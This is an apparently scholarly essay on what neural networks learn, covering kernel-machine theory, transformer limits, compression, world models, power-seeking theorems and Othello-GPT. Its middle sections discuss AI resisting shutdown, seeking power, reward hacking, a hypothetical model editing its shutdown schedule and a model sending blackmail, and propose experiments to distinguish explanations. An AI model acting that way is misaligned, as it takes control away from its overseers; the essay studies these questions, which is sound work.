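Networks don't simply prefer the rule with the shortest description. A parity rule, for example, tests whether an odd number of selected bits in a string are 1. The rule takes one line to write down, and ordinary algebra quickly recovers it from examples. Yet Barzilai (2026) notes in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that researchers strongly believe standard gradient training can't learn parity rules efficiently in the networks people use in practice.

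### Networks as kernel machines

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos tried to say what gradient training always produces. His answer was a kernel machine, which stores its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input $x$ with each of them:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $a_i$ is the weight of example $i$. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proved that a model trained by gradient descent has approximately this form, whatever its architecture.

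The proof needs little more than the chain rule. A training step on example $x_i$ moves the parameters so as to improve the output there. How much the same step changes the output at $x$ depends on whether the two outputs are sensitive to the same parameters, which we can measure by the dot product of their gradients. If the steps are tiny, the output at $x$ changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L_i'\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i),$$

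where $L_i'$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output as the initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. The kernel is the dot product, summed along the path that the parameters took.

Domingos concluded that deep networks memorize their data and match new inputs against it, and doubted the common view that they discover new representations. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the formula to the expected output of networks trained with small random batches and with Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent.

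The theorem is right, but "mere interpolation" is a misleading name for what it allows. Take the model $f(x) = wx$, start it at $w = 0$, and train it on the points (1,2) and (2,4) by reducing the squared error. Training moves $w$ to 2, and Domingos's formula becomes

$$f(x) = 0.4\,(x \cdot 1) + 0.8\,(x \cdot 2) = 2x.$$

This is a weighted comparison with two stored examples. It also gives the right answer for doubling, 2,000, at $x = 1{,}000$, an input 500 times as large as the largest training input.

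A trained network also isn't a kernel machine in the usual sense. An ordinary kernel machine's weights are fixed once training ends, but in Domingos's formula the weights $a_i$ depend on the new input $x$, as he concedes in a remark. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, conclude that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for finished networks, but that version requires the loss derivative to stay constant throughout training, and a language model's log loss doesn't meet this condition.

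The network also learns the kernel. Two inputs count as similar when the model's gradients at those inputs point in similar directions, and these gradients change during training. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart and still count as similar. Likewise, if a network has learned what a fork is in chess (a move that attacks two pieces at once), two positions with no piece on the same square may count as similar because both allow a fork. Comparing positions this way is close to what people usually mean by having a concept.

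Domingos argues that gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. Barzilai's theorem shows how much that selection can help on a task whose input is $m$ blocks of bits. Each block has a hidden rule requiring some of its bits to have particular values, and the answer is yes if at least one block satisfies its rule. A two-layer network learns this task, whatever the distribution of inputs, in a time whose logarithm grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$. Any method that fixes its features beforehand and learns only their weights needs a number of features whose logarithm grows at least in proportion to $m$, which is far more when $m$ is large. Barzilai's network is far smaller than a language model and is trained by an unusual two-stage method, so we can't infer from the theorem how much learned features matter in practice.

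The kernel formula can't settle the dispute over language models, because it would also hold for a network that searched for checkmate, if gradient descent produced one. In reinforcement learning, the training examples include the model's own outputs, so a similar formula would compare new inputs partly with text that no human wrote.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some theorems limit what a transformer can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps before each token, however long the input is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. If the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a circuit of constant depth can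 simulate the transformer. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates.

For example, suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists a long series of swaps. The obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to make the swaps in order. If a standard conjecture called TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true, no transformer of fixed depth can find the final positions in a single pass for lists of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) derives a similar limit from the same conjecture for following a chain of links to its end. These limits concern arbitrarily long inputs, so a given model may still track ten swaps correctly.

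Chain of thought removes the limit, since the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back. The benefit depends on how much the model writes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), about $\log n$ steps add little for an input of length $n$, while a number of steps proportional to $n$ makes transformers clearly more powerful on sequential problems. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on length, they can simulate any computer program (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the proofs). Real models can't do this, because they store numbers at a fixed precision and can read only a limited amount of text.

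Experiments on small problems agree with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested four arithmetic problems, and on the three that require sequential work, transformers could express the correct function only by using chain of thought. Results from a larger model are harder to interpret. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result for OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, whose pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. At a factor of two, five more operations would cut the pass rate to 1/32 of its starting value. Either a limit on sequential computation or LeCun's assumption of an independent chance of error at every step could explain this drop.

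These theorems weaken Ruthenis's flowchart argument. A finite flowchart can only approximate a general intelligence because it runs out of entries, but a finite set of rules can handle an unlimited number of cases if it has unlimited scratch paper. For example, the rules for long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length. A transformer that reads its own output could in principle follow similar rules.

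Most of the theory doesn't address whether training puts such rules into the network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes one exception, a result about an idealized learner that always chooses the least complex transformer that fits every input up to a given length. For a certain class of problems, that transformer also works on longer inputs. This learner favors simplicity by definition, but nobody has shown that gradient descent on a large model does too.

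### Prediction as compression

The argument that prediction leads to general intelligence starts from the link between pretraining loss and compression. An efficient code gives short strings to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones, and the ideal length for a message of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A model's pretraining loss on a text is the text's total code length under the model's probabilities, divided by the number of tokens and expressed in different units. So a model that lowers its loss on a text also compresses that text better.

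A predictor can compress text further if it captures more of the process that produced the text. Suppose a file records each chess move by its starting and ending squares. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 such pairs, so a predictor with no information about chess needs about 12 bits per move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a predictor that uses the rules needs about 4.9 bits, and one that also uses the patterns in strong players' choices needs fewer. The argument is that a good enough predictor of all human writing must model physics, arithmetic and people's plans, because the writing reflects them.

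Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the exact version of this ideal. It considers every program $p$ that could run on some universal computer, and gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much, so this is an inductive bias towards short programs. The predicted probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. If a program of $k$ bits describes the true source of the data, then coding the data with $M$ takes at most about $k$ bits more than the best possible code, however long the data go on. The method can therefore learn any pattern that a computer can generate. Unfortunately nobody can compute $M$, because no general procedure can determine what every program will eventually output.

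Pretraining partly resembles this ideal. If each text appears only once, the training procedure measures the loss on it before updating the parameters on it, so storing old texts helps only to the extent that new ones repeat them. The model's limited size also matters. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* contrasts memorized behaviors, which take up more capacity as the variety of tasks grows, with learning algorithms, which take up a constant amount. With unlimited resources, either could produce the same behavior. On this view, the skeptic's best claim is that language models are too inefficient to become general at a practical size, and no single impressive result refutes that claim.

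The argument from prediction is weaker than it looks because its conclusion applies only to predictors with nearly the lowest possible loss. Much of the loss on a text comes from names and choices of wording, so a model can reduce its loss considerably without getting better at proofs. A perfect predictor would also reproduce people's mistakes. For example, the best prediction of a beginner's next chess move may well be a blunder.

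In 2025 the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth tested whether models trained on text can do something like Solomonoff induction in context, learning from the prompt without any change to their parameters. Wyeth adapted a Google DeepMind tool that runs random programs and records their output, and used it to collect 10,000 strings of zeros and ones. Models from OpenAI's old GPT-2 family predicted each digit from the ones before it. They all easily beat statistical models that predict from the last few digits, even though the statistical models had trained on 10,000 other strings from the same source. A transformer trained specifically for the task did only a little better than GPT-2, though Wyeth gave it about a tenth as many training steps as DeepMind had used.

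This result mildly supports the general-intelligence account, since the GPT-2 models were not trained on this task. But the larger models did not consistently outperform the smaller ones, which they should if scale brings a model closer to Solomonoff induction. Random programs also tend to print simple repeating patterns, so an ability to continue repetitions might explain much of the result. Wyeth thought it remained unclear whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work.

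Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, used numerical functions, for which they knew the best achievable answers more precisely. They generated random functions with one to four inputs from Gaussian processes, which let them choose how smooth the functions were. In the main tests, Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters received up to 49 example inputs with slightly noisy outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. They compared the models' errors with those of two simpler methods. One copied the output of the nearest example, and the other was a regression using the same Gaussian process that had generated the function.

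The models' errors were well below those of copying and generally approached those of the regression as the number of examples grew. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. In some cases the models beat the regression. Nothing could beat an optimal regression on average, so this one probably gave only a rough lower bound on the error.

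These results refute the crudest version of the narrow account, in which a model only finds the closest example and repeats its answer. But the regression is a kernel method that predicts a weighted sum of the example outputs, so a model that matches it has learned to interpolate well from a prompt. This is impressive for a text predictor and fits the broad account, but the experiment tests only interpolation.

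Akata and colleagues also tried to measure the models' inductive bias by asking which kind of curve made their predictions most probable. For functions of one input, rough curves did, but the measure favored rough curves even when applied to a regression that assumed smooth ones. Retraining gave clearer results. Training a small set of added parameters on smooth functions moved the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions towards smooth curves and reduced its error on new smooth functions. Training the model to imitate correct answers often made its predictions match rough functions less well, while reinforcement learning improved the match for both rough and smooth functions. Later training can therefore change a model's inductive bias, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

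### Competent agents and world models

One theorem shows what a system must have learned, given what it can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states. When an agent takes a given action in a given state, the environment moves to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

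Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover the environment's probabilities. If $q$ is one of these probabilities and $\hat{q}$ is the observer's estimate of it, then

$$|\hat{q} - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, the error is still at most about 0.07 for goals of 1,001 steps.

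The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and to commit at the start to either at most 60 openings or more than 60. It succeeds if the result matches its commitment, so a competent agent will commit to the more likely result. We can then raise the threshold until the agent switches, and estimate from that point how often the lever works. This doesn't work for an agent that only needs to bring about the immediate next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without having learned the probabilities.

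They also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The result undermines the hope of building a general agent that doesn't learn how its environment works. It is less informative about language models, because they observe only part of their environment and people disagree about whether they are competent at a wide enough range of goals. The theorem concerns information that an observer can extract from an agent's behavior, so it doesn't imply that the agent contains a separate representation of the world or uses one to plan. A table that listed a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, though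 filling it in would require an enormous amount of data or computation. The theorem also doesn't imply that a system would have goals of its own, because the goals in it come from outside the system. Theorems about when agents seek power need further assumptions.

### Whether training finds the procedure

Courtois and colleagues isolated the question these theorems leave open by training a standard image network to fill in shapes from their outlines. A simple procedure solves this task by moving along each row of pixels and switching between outside and inside at every border pixel. After training on many shapes, the network became almost 100% accurate, but it failed on shapes that differed too much from the training set. On one of them, its answer overlapped the correct one by only 51%.

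They then designed a small network that could carry out the procedure exactly on a single row of 128 pixels. A width of 2 was enough to do this, but training never reached the solution at widths below 8 unless it started very close to the right parameters. At width 8 and above, training reached the solution, and a network trained on rows with 10 border pixels made errors of about one in ten million on rows with 20. After a slight change to the architecture, training no longer reached the solution at any width. A much larger version learned an approximation with an error of about 0.1% on rows with 10 border pixels and 1% on rows with 20.

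The broad account requires the first of these outcomes, in which fitting examples produces a general procedure. The last is close to Ruthenis's picture of an approximation that gets worse away from its training data. Courtois and colleagues could not have used the theory so far to predict that a width of 8 would work and a width of 7 would not, and such a prediction is even less feasible for a network with billions of parameters.

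Experiments therefore have to determine which procedure a large language model learned in training and how far it generalizes. The most useful test problems are longer than those in training, or differ in some other known respect, because the candidate functions give the same outputs on familiar inputs. Researchers should also test models with and without a chain of thought, since a failure without one may reflect the limit on sequential steps rather than a missing skill. A model that passes both tests might still be using a different procedure from the one the researchers expected, and they have to examine its internal computation to find out.

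## Agency theory and when goals lead to seeking power

Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models takes an agent's goals as given. Agency theorists also take goals as given when they argue for instrumental convergence. Their argument is older than large language models, and its early versions left out several assumptions that matter when we apply it to these models.

### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates these drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More energy and hardware would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them, and its goal gives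 it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

The argument assumes that the robot takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Omohundro defends this assumption with a result from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel only to return to where it started. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like a maximizer of expected utility. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a system that can't rewrite itself or that loses little from being inconsistent.

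Chess is also a convenient example because there is always another game to play and the robot has no other goal. A robot built to play one game would have a reason to stay switched on only until that game ended. One that also had the goal of obeying its owner would have to weigh obedience against playing chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two general theses in *The superintelligent will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with "a wide range" of final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping their current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. To check the second thesis, we need some way to count final goals.

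### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to predict what an agent will tend to do when we don't know its values. In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice. If it goes left, it enters a shutdown state that it can never leave. If it goes right, it can pick any one of three other final states. It knows all this and heads for the state it values most. Since we don't know its values, we draw the value of each of the four states independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. With $n$ states on the right, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.9% for 999 states.

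Turner and colleagues' version applies even to an agent whose values we know. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 10 and the other three states at 1, 2 and 3, so it goes left. There are 24 ways to shuffle these values among the states, and in 18 of them the 10 lands on a state to the right, so the agent goes right instead. They prove a general version for suitably separate sets of options. If the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, at least as many shufflings favor the first action as favor the second.

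They also define the power of a state $s$ as the average value an agent could get from it onwards, across the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ gives the value of each state, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total value the agent can collect starting from $s$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. The formula subtracts the value of the current state because the agent can no longer change it, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state where the agent can choose among three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

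In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most ways of assigning values to these outcomes, even though few of those ways resemble the game's real scoring.

The 3/4 probability depends on several assumptions, including that the agent chooses optimally. If it picked a direction at random, it would go right half the time whatever its values. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the results about power to agents that fall short of the best possible value by at most a fixed amount, but nobody can guarantee that a trained model stays within such a limit. The agent must also look ahead. If it cared only about the next state, it would compare a single state on each side and go right with probability 1/2. Finally, it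 must know its environment, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable.

The most important assumption is that values are drawn the same way for every state. If developers make shutdown the most valued state in 90% of their agents, and the other 10% have random values, only 7.5% of the agents go right, away from shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with long horizons tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

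### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw, then works out which choices this makes more likely. In a single decision between two options, random desires favor neither. Suppose the agent that goes right lands in one of the three states by chance instead of choosing. The expected value of going right is then the average of three draws, and if the distribution is symmetrical, this average is as likely to fall below the value of shutdown as above it. The probability that the agent prefers going right drops from 3/4 to 1/2, so the original result depends on the agent being able to choose later.

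Gallow finds that agents with random desires have three biases. They favor options that leave less to chance, options that allow more choices later, and keeping their current desires. As an example of the third bias, suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Judged by its current desires, the first path offers the better of two outcomes and the second offers only one. If all the outcomes' values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

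None of these biases is a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent biased towards having more choices later will tend to play roulette. A defender can reply that the example is contrived, because survival and more choices usually go together outside such games. But that reply depends on facts about the agent's situation, which Gallow argues we can't do without.

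Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how much effort and time it would take. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money wouldn't be worth the effort. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it gathered resources first.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This argument shows that dropping a goal need not be irrational. It is weaker against the prediction that systems which choose actions by their forecast results will preserve their goals, because such a system can foresee, before the change, that its later self will stop working towards its present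 goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on how much power an agent would seek. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection, and point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

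Thorstad also objects to the way the argument counts states. Suppose someone replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. With 97 states in Dreamland and three elsewhere, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 97%. If defenders of the theorem accept this, developers have an easy way to make any agent harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all 97 states about equally, they give up the assumption that each state's value is drawn independently, which the original argument needed.

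A second objection is that the share of shuffled values favoring an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Thorstad could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values only the first. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle those values favor a crime, the same fraction as in the shutdown example. But Thorstad doesn't help her by luck, because the process that formed Thorstad's values didn't pick them by shuffling. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment.

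One reply is that later work is closer to real training. In an online discussion, Elstner agreed that Turner's results describe what happens when someone picks from a collection of agents, but cited work by Victoria Krakovna to support a claim about individual trained agents. In 2023 Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and proved that under some simplifying conditions it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof excludes the goals that training would have ruled out, but still treats the agent's goal as a random draw from those that remain. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments therefore applies to it as well. Turner has since rejected counting arguments as evidence about what training produces.

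The critics are right about the counting, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on it. A robot that wants to play chess avoids being switched off because it could no longer play, and the number of other things it could do while switched on is irrelevant. Instrumental convergence is therefore most plausible for a system that we already have reason to think pursues a goal, if the goal requires action and more time or resources would always help. We can infer little from it about a system whose goals are limited or unknown.

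### From imperfect objectives to resistance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) tries to show that ordinary failures of training can lead to the same danger. A network can't represent the ideal function exactly, it learns from a limited sample, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. The trained model therefore almost certainly doesn't satisfy its objective perfectly, and the objective is itself only a rough formal version of what the developers want.

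These gaps may be harmless at first and become serious as optimization gets stronger. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose developers train 1,000 candidate models whose true worth follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true worth for 999 of them, but one has found a flaw in the scoring and gets 100 regardless. A model picked at random from the 100 highest scorers has an expected worth of about 1.7, but the top scorer is the model that exploits the flaw, and its expected worth is 0, or less if doing so causes damage.

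Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results suggesting that the effect of optimizing a score depends on whether the true worth or the gap between score and worth has more extreme values. If the gap does, further optimization can make things worse. They consider this a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in many directions that the objective doesn't constrain. Their argument also relies on instrumental convergence. A system that keeps running and expands its abilities can reach more high-scoring outcomes, and human controls block some of these, so strong optimization favors resisting the controls. They conclude that developers need to set a limit on optimization in advance, because nobody can predict where the harm begins.

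The first half of this argument is a good reason to expect reward hacking, but the second half assumes instrumental convergence without proving it. The two halves are also in tension. If training is too imperfect to instill the intended goal, we need a reason to think it will still produce a model that competently pursues some other goal. One possible reason is that the ability to plan helps with nearly every training task, while the right goal is specific to what the developers wanted. But this doesn't follow from the errors that Maier and colleagues describe.

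Thorstad doubts that a badly stated objective must lead to disaster when the system understands language. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors to run trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give people tumors. It answered that it would not, and explained that its goal would be to reduce suffering. This shows that the model can recognize the intended meaning, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act during a long task with tools.

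### Models as simulators of characters

All these arguments assume that the system has goals. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that we shouldn't think of a pretrained language model this way. The model has learned to continue texts by and about people with opposing aims. Janus compares the model to the laws of a simulated world, and the characters in its output to things in that world. A character can want to win a war, but the same model would write the enemy's lines just as readily.

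We can write a simplified version of this idea as a sum over the characters $c$ who might be speaking:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{text}).$$

Suppose rebellious machines resist shutdown in 80% of stories and other characters do so in 1%. If the prompt is a dull maintenance log that makes it 1% likely that the character is a rebellious machine, the model will write resistance about 1.8% of the time. If the prompt reads like the start of a thriller and raises that likelihood to 60%, the model will write resistance about 48% of the time, even though staying on is equally useful in both cases.

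On this account, self-preservation is imitation, so it should appear when the text suggests a character who would fight for its life and disappear when the text suggests an ordinary program. The same model should also write the part of the technician who shuts that character down, and it should not try to carry one character's aims into the next conversation.

Later versions focus on a single character, or persona. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role without committing to a single character. If a user playing twenty questions with a model regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, which suggests that no object was fixed in advance. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a "persona selection model", in which pretraining teaches a network many characters, and later training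 selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

The persona version predicts more stable behavior than janus's version, because the same character appears in almost every conversation. It also predicts that training a model on one kind of behavior will produce others that fit the same character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then began saying in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans. A malicious character might well hold such opinions, even though writing flawed code doesn't require them.

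Imitation can still cause harm, since a model with access to email that plays a blackmailer can send a threat to a real person. Reinforcement learning also makes the simulator account less reliable, because the actions it reinforces may not fit any character in the training text. And an assistant persona that kept the same aims in every setting would be an agent by the agency account's definition. The two accounts would then differ mainly on where the persona's attitude to shutdown came from, and whether that attitude would change if staying on stopped being useful.

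### Three claims about seeking power

A model that is repairing a program might find a note saying that its operator will switch the model off at noon, before the repair is finished. If the model then edits the shutdown schedule, people might take this as evidence for any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the model edited the schedule to get the time it needed for one task. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect this from any system that is good at finishing tasks and has learned no rule against it. A stronger claim is that the model has a goal that it keeps when the task changes and will pursue even if that makes it do worse on its current task. Power-seeking theorems don't support this claim, because they assume a goal and derive what an agent with that goal should do. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such a goal.

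The third claim is that the model values power whatever it is doing. This could happen if resources helped in so many training tasks that the model came to seek them for their own sake, as some people come to value money. Most fears of a takeover depend on the second or third claim, but a single case of resistance establishes at most the first, and imitation of a character could also explain it.

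Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what we would expect under each, provided the model doesn't hide its behavior.

| Change to the test | Useful step in one task | Persistent goal | Values power generally | Imitates a character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the goal needs more time | Resistance continues | Depends on the story |
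| A new, unrelated task offers a chance to serve the earlier aim at a small cost | Ignores the chance | Takes it | Takes it only if it brings power | Depends on the story |
| The model can get extra access that helps neither the task nor the suspected goal | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it | Depends on the story |
| The incentives stay the same, but the prompt suggests a different character | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large change |

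The third test is the hardest to set up. Almost any resource might help with a large, open-ended goal, so a model with such a goal may take the extra access just in case. The access therefore has to expire before it could be useful, and the model has to know this. Testing for persistent goals also requires many unrelated tasks, because a model might serve the earlier aim once by chance or because the new prompt reminded it of the old one.

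## Experiments on purpose-built training tasks

Large language models train on so much text that outsiders can't tell which rules and examples it contained. Researchers who want to know what fitting produces therefore build small tasks around a rule they choose. They train a network on some of the possible inputs and test it on others. Then they check whether it learned the rule or a substitute that agrees with the rule on familiar inputs.

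### Two definitions of a world model

People often describe success at such a task as learning a world model, but they mean different things by it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define it by what is inside the network. Suppose a network reads a description of a situation $w$, such as a list of moves in a board game, and $z(w)$ is the vector of its internal activations at some layer. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the part of the situation that interests us, such as which piece stands on each square. The network contains a world model if

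$$g(z(w)) = \varphi(w)$$

for some simple function $g$, usually a linear one. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position by itself from whatever traces of the moves the activations contain.

For a network to have learned the model, the definition also requires that no equally simple function could read the position directly from the input. To show that the network uses the model, researchers must alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Correct answers alone don't show that a network has a model, since a lookup table can predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modeling the game.

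In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead study how a network learns a new task. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics from data on planets' motion should need only a few examples to learn to calculate a force. A network can pass one of these tests and do badly on the other.

### A board inside a text predictor

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token that named a square, such as "C5", and the training data did not include the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

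The network can't have done this by memorizing games. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, but a probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

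To test whether the network used this board, they edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. The network's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked at least as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06. The training data could not have contained those positions, so this result is strong evidence that the network does not rely on surface statistics.

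Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for these categories was up to 99.6% accurate, while a linear probe for black and white reached only 75%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

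The network's method of filling in this board is less impressive. A person following a game updates the board after every move, but a network with eight layers can't make 60 updates one after another in a single pass. A team that analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably uses many local heuristics instead. For example, when a player has just taken A4 and discs already stand on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's color. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, but later layers correct the mistakes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, so it must have some shortcut.

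Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer that had already learned to play legal moves in Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the transformer on 100 labeled examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. It scored 0.62 at giving different boards different labels, while the untrained one scored 0.84. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. Its original training had required it to distinguish boards only by their legal moves.

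When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to predict which color had more discs, earlier Othello training raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. This result suggests they go too far in concluding that these networks don't use the board when they learn new tasks.

The crudest narrow fitting account, in which a network strings together memorized sequences, predicted none of this. The broad account allows for both the board and the heuristics, but it didn't predict how the network would combine them. The heuristics fit Ruthenis's picture of an approximation that works well on inputs like the training data. However, Othello-GPT is large for such a simple game, so it had room for thousands of special rules. A language model has to cover far more subjects with its parameters, which may lead it to learn more reusable rules.

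### An exact algorithm for clock arithmetic

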